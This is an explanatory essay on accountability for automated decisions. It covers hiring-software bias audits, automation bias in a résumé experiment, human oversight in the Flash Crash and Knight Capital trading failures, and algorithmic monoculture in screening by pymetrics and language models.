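Vendors' secrecy is another obstacle. Kleinberg and colleagues worry about it mainly when public agencies buy software, because an agency that can't build its own system depends on the vendor. The vendor can charge a high price for updates, so the agency may keep using predictions based on old data. A small employer would be in much the same position.

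Researchers can run these tests if they get the data. Bommasani and colleagues found clear racial disparities by analysing applications that pymetrics had screened, and Coots and colleagues used a lender's proprietary records. But a company that expects embarrassing results is less likely to share its data, so published audits may make automated decisions look better than they are.

The bank and its vendor already have what they need to test the model, and testing could help them avoid lawsuits and find analysts they would otherwise miss. But if the bank finds that its model penalises career breaks and keeps using it, a rejected applicant could use that finding against the bank in court.

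A legal duty to keep records would help with this, because the bank couldn't avoid scrutiny by failing to save the evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that storage could be expensive, but they note that after the 2008 financial crisis US law made firms record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Keeping records is harder when a model is constantly retrained, because the version that rejected someone may be gone by the time she complains. A bank that retrained its model every night would have to save each night's version and the data behind it.

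A regulator could then demand the model and run the tests without waiting for the graduate to suspect anything. Until somebody has that power and uses it, she is no better able to prove discrimination by a model than by a manager. She may be worse off, because her lawyer could have questioned a manager in court.

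## Whether a person in charge can correct or stop the system

Employers often say that their software only makes recommendations and that a manager decides. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Human review can protect applicants from a bad model if managers catch its mistakes, but when managers approve whatever the software recommends, the review mostly changes who is blamed for those mistakes.

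### What a supervisor needs

In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston say that people control a situation when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. To check an applicant's red label, a hiring manager would need the application, time to read it, some idea of what lowered the score, and enough knowledge of the job to notice what the model had missed.

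Human oversight doesn't help if the person in charge can't change the result. Grote and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots could not override flawed software before the planes crashed. A manager may be formally allowed to overrule a recommendation but have to write a justification each time, while agreeing takes one click.

He also needs a reason to disagree. If he overrules a red label and the new analyst does badly, his boss may ask why he ignored the software. But nobody will know if he accepts the label and a good analyst goes to work somewhere else. So agreeing with a rejection is safer for him, unless the bank also checks whether he rejected people it should have hired.

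The bank could hold the manager accountable for mistakes to make him more careful. But Grote and colleagues discuss earlier findings that accountability reduces people's biases only if they understand those biases and their effects. They argue that a firm increases its risks when it holds people accountable for results they can't control, or doesn't hold the people with control accountable. Both can happen at once if whoever chose the software passes the accountability down to the manager, who then becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

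### The résumé experiment

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct biased recommendations when they have the applications in front of them. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and got usable results from 528. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The study covered 16 occupations. Eight, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, paid roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the other eight, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

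All the candidates were men. Two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. Their names and memberships of student or cultural groups indicated their race. These four had similarly good work histories, which Wilson and colleagues checked by having 40 other people rate them. The fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers discarded trials in which a participant chose him, since that suggested the participant wasn't paying attention, and trials with an error in the recommendations. This left 1,526 scenarios.

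Each participant made four decisions, the first without any advice. The other three came with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, in random order:

- Neutral recommendations favoured one white candidate and one non-white candidate.
- Moderately biased recommendations favoured one race about three quarters of the time. Wilson and colleagues based this on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés.
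- Severely biased recommendations favoured both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

Participants chose three of the four qualified men, so they always picked two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated probability that they chose two white candidates.

| Recommendations | Higher-paid jobs | Lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
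| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Without advice, participants showed little racial bias, and neutral advice made no significant difference. Under moderate bias, they favoured each group about as often as the software did. Under severe bias, they followed its advice about 90% of the time for higher-paid jobs and 85% for lower-paid ones.

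These figures probably overstate how gullible people were. The four candidates were about equally good, so a participant who couldn't choose between them might sensibly have used the recommendation to break the tie. One severely biased shortlist was also weak evidence that the system was unfair. Two of the six possible pairs were of the same race, so a fair system that picked at random would produce such a shortlist a third of the time.

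A manager who reviews one shortlist at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them, even if the software favours the same race every time. To find the pattern, someone has to compare hundreds of shortlists, as a separate job from approving each one.

Participants who doubted the software could still be swayed by it. Among those who thought its recommendations were poor, severe bias in favour of non-white candidates still lowered the probability of choosing two white candidates for a higher-paid job by about 45 percentage points. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Perhaps they found the stereotypical bias easier to recognise. Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly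 willing to accept the AI's biases."

All participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how closely they associate a race with high or low status by how quickly they sort words and pictures. Those who took it before choosing candidates made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped than those who took it afterwards. For instance, they were more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for higher-paid jobs.

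Employers shouldn't rely on that figure yet. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and people's scores on the test didn't predict their choices. The effect also wasn't specific to biased advice. The test may have made people think about stereotypes without making them better at questioning software. If so, it would do little against a model whose bias ran the other way.

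The experiment has other limits. The participants were members of the public who were paid $8.65 each and would never work with anyone they chose. The researchers wrote the résumés with ChatGPT and simulated the recommendations rather than using a real hiring system. A professional recruiter with a vacancy to fill might read more carefully, although participants who had hired people before were no more resistant than the others.

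Wilson and Caliskan, two of the researchers, argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025) that policies requiring a human reviewer don't address this influence. The experiment supports them for reviewers who see the recommendation first and have a minute for each résumé. It doesn't test what would happen if reviewers had to record their own choice before seeing the software's, which seems an obvious thing to try.

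### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when their own judgement or other evidence should correct it. It can lead them to accept bad advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found both mistakes in settings such as aviation, and there is evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for the result.

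The same report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. So an employer that makes managers fill in a form to reopen a rejection should expect them to reopen fewer rejections, including fewer wrong ones.

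People also make the opposite mistake of resisting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* reviews research in which people did this although they knew that the algorithm was more accurate and that ignoring it would cost them money. The aversion was often stronger among experts in the subject. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, cites a paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on how people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

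In some settings, people reject correct advice more often than they follow incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other, but rejected correct advice about 45% of the time in both. Based on the underlying counts, these percentages appear to be shares of all decisions, so the gap between the two kinds of error may partly reflect how much of the advice was correct. Still, the 45% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply do what a computer tells them.

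The results may differ because people could learn more about the quality of the advice in some cases than in others. Participants in the résumé experiment never found out whether a recommendation was wrong, and they had no strong preference of their own. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI when a task was easy, and less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. An expert who has just watched the software fail at something she does well has much better reason to ignore its advice, although she may then ignore good advice too.

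A hiring manager sees the poor analysts the software recommended but never the good ones it rejected. He might therefore come to distrust its recommendations to hire but still trust its rejections, when a wrongly rejected graduate needs him to question the rejections.

Employers can't judge how well managers supervise software by how often they overrule it. Suppose the software makes recommendations on 100 applications and 90 are right. A manager who overrules ten at random will, on average, correct one mistake and create nine, leaving 82 right decisions instead of 90. To improve on the software, the manager has to know which recommendations to question. An employer could check this by having a second person assess some of the same applications without seeing the software's results.

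### The Flash Crash

The bank could give its manager more time, since sending a rejection a week later does no serious harm. A trading firm can't do this with every trade, because its programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and a price may be gone before anyone has read it.

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy the E-Mini had fallen 55% since early morning, to $2.65 billion.

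| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on its shares. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, get rid of about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
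| 2:45:28 | Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back to normal prices. |

The fund's program followed a very simple rule. It aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. If $V_{t-1}$ is the number of contracts that everyone traded in one minute, its target for the next minute was

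$$s_t = 0.09\,V_{t-1}$$

If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 150,000, the program would try to sell 13,500, even though there were no more real buyers than before. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, by the economist Donald Marron (2010), summarises this as a feedback loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume led to faster selling.

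The fund had sold as many contracts once before in the previous year. That time, staff entered some trades by hand and used programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On May 6 the fund used a program with no price limit, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. The most important human decision was therefore to start that program on a bad day for the market.

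Twenty minutes was long enough for someone watching the fund's screen to stop the program, but only if they realised it was helping to cause the fall, when the news from Europe offered another explanation. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, nobody could have understood what was happening quickly enough to approve or refuse each trade.

People did step in elsewhere, and this made some things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move so staff could decide what to do. They had to consider whether the prices were errors, how much money the firm might lose, and whether something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or traded less, and a significant number left the market. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume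 had risen nearly tenfold.

Each of these decisions may have been sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left some sellers with almost no buyers. Programs then matched the sellers' orders with "stub quotes", unrealistic prices that firms post only to meet a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from the securities' earlier value, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, later cancelled those trades.

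Euromoney's *Securities trading* (2010) quotes market participants who doubt the regulators' account that the fund's sale caused the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a research presentation based on detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause it and traded much as they had on the previous three days. Whatever triggered the crash, this finding suggests that watching for unusual behaviour might not prevent such events, because traders who behaved as usual still passed contracts around while the price fell.

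### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of a software installation mistake, which the SEC describes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. It needed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that began that morning. In the preceding days, a technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

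The eighth server still held code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold for a customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and never tested Power Peg again. The new code then reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

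After the market opened, the seven updated servers worked properly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them, because it received no signal to stop. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to an order. But the account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

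The monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings and didn't display the limits on each account, so anyone using it had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Meanwhile, the technology staff tried to find the fault with the system still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

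Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. It then held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short, so it owed shares it didn't own. A person taking five seconds to approve each trade would have needed about 231 days without a break.

Knight's program and the mutual fund's program both followed fixed rules that a programmer could read, and neither used machine learning. The people in charge still lost control of the results because the programs acted too fast for anyone to supervise them as they ran. Understanding the code might have helped Knight's staff a week earlier, but by 9:35 a.m. they needed a way to stop the program before they understood it.

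### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

If people can't judge each trade, they can decide beforehand what a program may not do. They might limit the size of an order, its price or the total amount a firm puts at risk. These limits have to block an order that breaks them before it reaches the exchange, because people would struggle to keep up with warnings sent afterwards too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, a working limit would have applied within about a second. (The account also held other positions, so staff might still have needed to sort out some legitimate trades.)

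US rules already required more than this. Under the SEC's market access rule, brokers must have controls to prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error he didn't notice. In its reviews, Knight had mostly checked whether existing controls worked and hadn't considered what would happen if the order program failed.

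Limits only work against the failures that people write them for. Knight blocked its program from sending orders at prices more than 9.5% worse than the best current quotes, but this limit didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. A firm can reduce this problem by capping total exposure, whatever its cause. The cap would also work on a program that learns, since nobody has to know why the program is trading.

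A kill switch disconnects a whole program, which is useful when something goes wrong that no limit covers, but somebody has to be willing to use it. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting systems could have meant turning away customers with valid orders. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A sensible rule would let them disconnect it first and explain later, with no penalty for a false alarm.

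The switch could also be automatic. Knight already shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups automatically when they passed a set limit on profit and loss. It could have shut down the order program in the same way, by comparing the orders that went in with those that came out. This would have required no judgement about the market, because 212 customer orders should not produce millions of trades.

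Exchanges can halt trading for everyone. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading on May 6 was too short for most people to work out why the price had fallen, yet selling eased and buyers came back. A market-wide halt also avoids some of the problems firms caused by pausing separately, because nobody has to keep selling after the buyers have left.

After the crash, regulators and exchanges introduced trial "circuit breakers" for individual shares. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped across the US for five minutes. A share that fell quickly from $50 to $45 would stop trading before anyone could sell it for a penny. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed, but none were triggered on May 6. The CFTC and SEC also considered price bands, which block trades outside a set range but let others continue.

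Trading halts prevent people who urgently need to sell from doing so. They work best when the reason for the price fall is temporary. A five-minute halt won't bring buyers back if investors have learned that the company is bankrupt.

SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had lost nearly 40 times that amount in the failure itself, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent it. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system. It fixed that problem without asking what else could send bad orders.

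Employers could borrow some of these controls. For example, a bank could hold back a batch of job rejections if the share of women recommended suddenly dropped, or have someone read a random sample before any were sent. Choosing what should trigger a pause would be harder than in trading, where losses are visible in dollars. A bank whose model had always rejected too many good applicants would see no sudden change.

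### What this means for the four views

Matthias thought people lost control of machines because machines learn. Knight's staff lost control of a program that didn't learn, so the problem is broader than he supposed. But it doesn't follow that nobody was responsible, because a firm has plenty of time to take precautions before it lets a program spend billions. Knight could have deleted the old code, had a second technician check the servers or connected its limits to its orders, and the SEC found that it lacked such controls.

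The Flash Crash is better evidence for a responsibility gap. It is fair to criticise the fund for ignoring price, but harsh to blame it for everything that followed, including other firms' decisions to stop buying. Even if each firm had tested its own program properly, it might not have known how the programs would affect one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's problem of many hands seems to fit this case better than Matthias's learning machine.

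People who think firms should answer for their systems can cite Knight, where the regulator penalised the company without having to decide how much blame the technician deserved. They can also cite the résumé experiment to argue that an employer doesn't fulfil its duty just by putting a manager between the software and the applicant. Caliskan, the experiment's senior author, told the University of Washington that she didn't want to hold users solely responsible, because the people who build these systems know the risks. But making firms answer for their own programs wouldn't have been enough in 2010, because prudent firms made matters worse by withdrawing from the market, and someone with authority over the whole market had to set the halts.

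The résumé experiment also strengthens Lazar's worry about concentrated power. If managers at many companies largely follow the same recommendations, whoever sets those recommendations can change who gets interviews without persuading a single manager. The trading cases support his argument much less. Knight moved prices for other investors, some of whom benefited, but it was not imposing terms on anyone and would have paid a lot to stop.

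The experiment gives supporters of automation some reason for optimism, because people who follow biased recommendations may follow fair ones too. Wilson told the university that well-adjusted models could lead people to make less biased decisions. However, her participants were already even-handed without advice, unlike the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, so the software had no bias to remove. Algorithm aversion may also limit the benefit, because experts such as the judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' bail example may be especially likely to ignore good advice.

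## Whether one system used by many employers shuts people out

If managers mostly follow their software, employers that buy the same software may all reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 over 60% of the hundred largest US companies used products from one vendor, HireVue. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

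### A silly rule, used once and used everywhere

A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces has a silly rule, but the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that he wrongs nobody, provided that the rule doesn't hide something like racial discrimination and he hasn't promised to use a different one. But if every employer adopted his rule, people with other shoelaces couldn't find work. Creel and Hellman think that would be a serious moral problem, even though no single employer would be doing anything worse than the first manager.

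They call a rule arbitrary if it serves the employer's own aims badly. A bank with such a rule will hire worse analysts than it could have, and its shareholders may complain. But it would be odd for a rejected applicant to say that the bank had a duty to her to pursue its own interests more efficiently.

Machine learning can produce arbitrary rules. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs partly based on snow in the picture, because photographers often take pictures of wolves in winter. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a vendor's data happened to be poor employees. The vendor's model might then reject everyone from that college. If only one bank used the model, the college's graduates would lose one opportunity, but if every bank used it, a coincidence in the data would keep them out of banking.

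Creel and Hellman conclude that the problem is the repeated exclusion, not the arbitrariness. Being unable to find work harms people so much that excluding them ought to be justified, and nobody can justify an arbitrary rule. A rule that picks good analysts has some justification, but Creel and Hellman doubt that an employer's convenience is always enough. A model could also treat men and women, or Black and white applicants, equally on average and still reject the same person at every employer that uses it.

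They say little about why exclusion is wrong, and rely on the fact that many moral theories would object to it. Their argument also leaves unclear who should answer for the result, since each bank can truthfully say that it turned her down only once. But it does weaken the reply that a rejected applicant can always go elsewhere, because going elsewhere helps her only if the next employer judges her differently.

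### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Employers may suffer from monoculture too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a group of firms can end up with worse employees because they all switched to a more accurate ranking. (Kleinberg also worked on the 2019 paper about discrimination and algorithms.)

A small example based on their model shows how. Two banks each want to hire one analyst, and three people apply, two of them suitable. Each bank can ask its own recruiter to rank the applicants or buy a ranking from a vendor, which sells both banks the same one. The banks then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

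Suppose each of the two recruiters ranks the unsuitable applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%, and they make their mistakes independently. The vendor's software ranks that applicant second half the time and last half the time, so its mistakes are as common as a recruiter's but less serious. The table shows the chance that a bank hires the unsuitable applicant.

| | The other bank uses its recruiter | The other bank uses the software |
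|---|---|---|
| This bank uses its recruiter | 24% | 27.5% |
| This bank uses the software | 10% | 25% |

Each bank is better off with the software whatever the other bank does, so both buy it. Each then makes a bad hire 25% of the time, up from 24% when both used recruiters.

When both banks use the software, the bank that hires first always gets someone suitable. The other has to take the runner-up on the same list, who is unsuitable half the time, so bad hires average 25% across the two banks. With separate recruiters, the first bank hires the unsuitable applicant 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, that applicant is still available, and the second bank's recruiter chooses them 35% of the time. The second bank therefore makes a bad hire 28% of the time, and the average across the two banks is 24%.

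Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for two firms. Let $\theta_H$ be the accuracy of the human rankings and $\theta_A$ that of the algorithm, and let $W_{HH}$ and $W_{AA}$ be the total quality of the people hired when both firms use humans or both use the algorithm. Under two conditions, for every $\theta_H$ there is some $\theta_A > \theta_H$ at which each firm does best to choose the algorithm, whatever its rival does, and yet

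$$W_{AA} < W_{HH}$$

One condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top person is on average better than its runner-up. The other is that a firm gains when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions hold in some, but not all, standard models of how people make ranking mistakes. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is better than having separate recruiters, because a second opinion adds little to a list that is nearly always right.

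The losses they calculate are also small. In an example with three applicants, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale where the best possible applicant is worth 1. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

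So this effect poses little risk to employers, at least in the cases worked out so far. The model also measures only how good the hired people are. Two of the three applicants get jobs whichever method the banks use, so it can't show whether the same person misses out every time. To find that out, researchers have to follow real applicants from one employer to the next.

### One vendor and 156 employers

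Bommasani and colleagues could do this because pymetrics, the vendor with the computer games, gave them its records from December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask them to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not change or block the findings.

They looked first for adverse impact, which in US employment law means a markedly lower selection rate for one group. To measure it, an investigator divides the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

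$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates calls for scrutiny if the gap is also too large to be plausibly due to chance. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of those from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the data in the same way and found no cause for concern.

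But the pooled figure combines unrelated jobs. The table shows a hypothetical vendor with two positions, each with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio of Black to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 700 (70%) | 600 (60%) | 1.17 |
| Financial analyst | 350 (35%) | 566 (56.6%) | 0.62 |
| Both together | 1,050 (52.5%) | 1,166 (58.3%) | 0.90 |

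The combined rates match those in the pymetrics data, and they pass. A Black applicant for the analyst job still faces a test that fails badly, and she gains nothing when the same vendor recommends many Black warehouse workers to another company.

US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.62%), and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.32%). These figures are adjusted because, with so many tests, some positions will fail by chance. Without the adjustment, the shares would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

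Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for the university, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of their applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

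Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and the analysis excluded positions with too few such applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the harm. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low because people who give their race may differ from those who don't.

Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. An employer may be able to show that the test serves a real business need, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. The results also don't show that pymetrics was worse than human recruiters. In a large experiment with fictitious résumés, Kline, Rose and Walters found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, but they measured it differently, so that figure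 isn't directly comparable to the 10.62%.

A single employer with its own test could have these gaps too, but they can be harder to detect when many employers use the same system. A vendor that serves 156 employers has a large pool of data in which good and bad results can cancel out. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software appears to let vendors merge data from several employers in this way.

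### Rejected from every position

Systemic rejection is the rejection of one person from every position to which that person applies. Some people will suffer this even if employers decide independently, just as some people who toss a coin four times get four tails. The software rejected 41.8% of applications to the average position. If every rejection were an independent event with that probability, the chance of ten in a row would be

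$$0.418^{10} \approx 0.00016$$

or about 0.02%. In fact, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation at all.

This simple sum exaggerates the gap, because some positions are harder to get than others. Someone who applied only to positions that reject 60% of applicants would have a 0.6% chance of ten rejections, nearly 40 times the figure above. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use each position's own rate. If $s_j$ is the share of applicants recommended for position $j$, and $J_i$ is the set of positions to which person $i$ applied, the expected share of $N$ people rejected everywhere is

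$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - s_j)$$

The product is one person's chance of failing at every position they applied to, and the sum averages that chance over everyone who sent the same number of applications. The actual rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. The result for the 35,712 people who applied to four positions is firmer. About 10% of them, or some 3,600, got no recommendation, whereas the simple calculation would predict about 3%, or 1,100.

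The software could produce this pattern because pymetrics reused applicants' game results, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. Two banks might give different weight to quick reactions, but both would be using results from the same session. In 42 cases, employers shared the same model, so an applicant to both would get an identical score. Few people applied to two employers with the same model, so most of the pattern must have come from different models producing the same result for an applicant.

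The researchers also tested what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models and got usable results for 939. Each of the 939 would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so no one in the sample would have been rejected by every model. But a recommendation for a warehouse job in another country wouldn't help the graduate much.

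In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions linked to their own choices by at least one shared applicant. They had to try 25 models before the risk of rejection by all of them fell below 0.1%. Ten models would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only means that a recruiter will see the application, so anyone who wanted an interview would probably have had to submit more applications.

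### Could the applicants explain it?

Employers might reject the same people because those people are worse at the work. A weak applicant would do badly even with ten human recruiters who had never met. Suppose employers decide independently, and each rejects 20% of strong applicants and 63.6% of weak ones. If half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, the average rejection rate is still 41.8%. Yet 8.3% of people who apply to four positions would be rejected from all of them, not far below the 10% that the researchers observed.

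These rates are invented, but they show that a result above the baseline isn't enough to prove the software is at fault. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. People also usually stop applying once they get a job, so those who apply to ten positions may include an unusually large number whom any employer would turn down.

To find out whether the pattern is specific to algorithms, the researchers examined data from Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The companies used a mixture of people and software, presumably from different vendors. The baseline worked well on this data. For example, it predicted that 33.3% of applicants to four positions would get no replies, and the actual figure was 28.9%. The researchers therefore suggest that the extra agreement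 in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the applicants were fictitious. Kline, Rose and Walters deliberately made their résumés about equally attractive to isolate the effect of characteristics such as race. That removed most of the differences in ability that could make separate employers agree about real people. We would expect nearly independent results from such résumés even if human recruiters often rejected the same real applicants everywhere. Bommasani's team also had to decide which résumés belonged to the same "person", and matched them on names and a few other details.

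A better test would follow real people who applied both to employers that shared a vendor and to employers that didn't. If the same applicants did badly everywhere, the software would be a less likely cause. If they did badly only with the shared vendor, the pattern would be hard to attribute to ability. Data on how some of the rejected applicants performed in similar jobs elsewhere would also help.

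Even if the games identify a real trait, someone who is consistently slow at a computer game may still be a good analyst. The study didn't test whether the scores predicted success at work, so the excess rejections could come from a useful test, a useless one, or some of each.

The study also counts recommendations, not final decisions. An applicant whom pymetrics declined to recommend four times may have got an interview anyway, or found a job through an employer that didn't use it. The data don't show whether the people pymetrics never recommended stayed out of work.

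### Language models as screeners

pymetrics built its models from games, before employers began to use language models to read résumés. A language model doesn't need an old test result, and an applicant can rewrite a résumé in an evening. Employers can also choose among models from many companies. But this variety may be less useful than it seems, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

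In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 20 models from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the pairs by hand. When the models' ratings differed from the human ones, they tended to differ in the same direction. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

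They then simulated employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked one of the 20 language models at random, about 20% got none. If all of them had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and left out the other 75%. Using different models helped a great deal, but applicants still had far less chance of an interview than 20 independent decisions would have given them. The researchers point out that some of the 20% may simply have been unsuited to the job.

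The result changes if employers have places to fill. In another simulation, 30 firms each hired one person from 60 applicants, so half the applicants went without a job whatever method the firms used. Those who were hired were more likely to get a firm they liked when all the firms used the same model, because applicants at the top of one firm's list were at the top of every list and could choose. Two members of the team, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, had predicted this from theory. On this account, monoculture can be good for applicants on average.

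But that average covers only people who found jobs. The applicants who gain are those the model already ranks highly, and the simulation doesn't track whether the others lose out again the next time they apply. An employer that interviews the same top-ranked applicants as everyone else will have to go further down the list when those applicants accept other offers. This limits how many people monoculture can keep out of work, but it does little for those at the bottom of the list.

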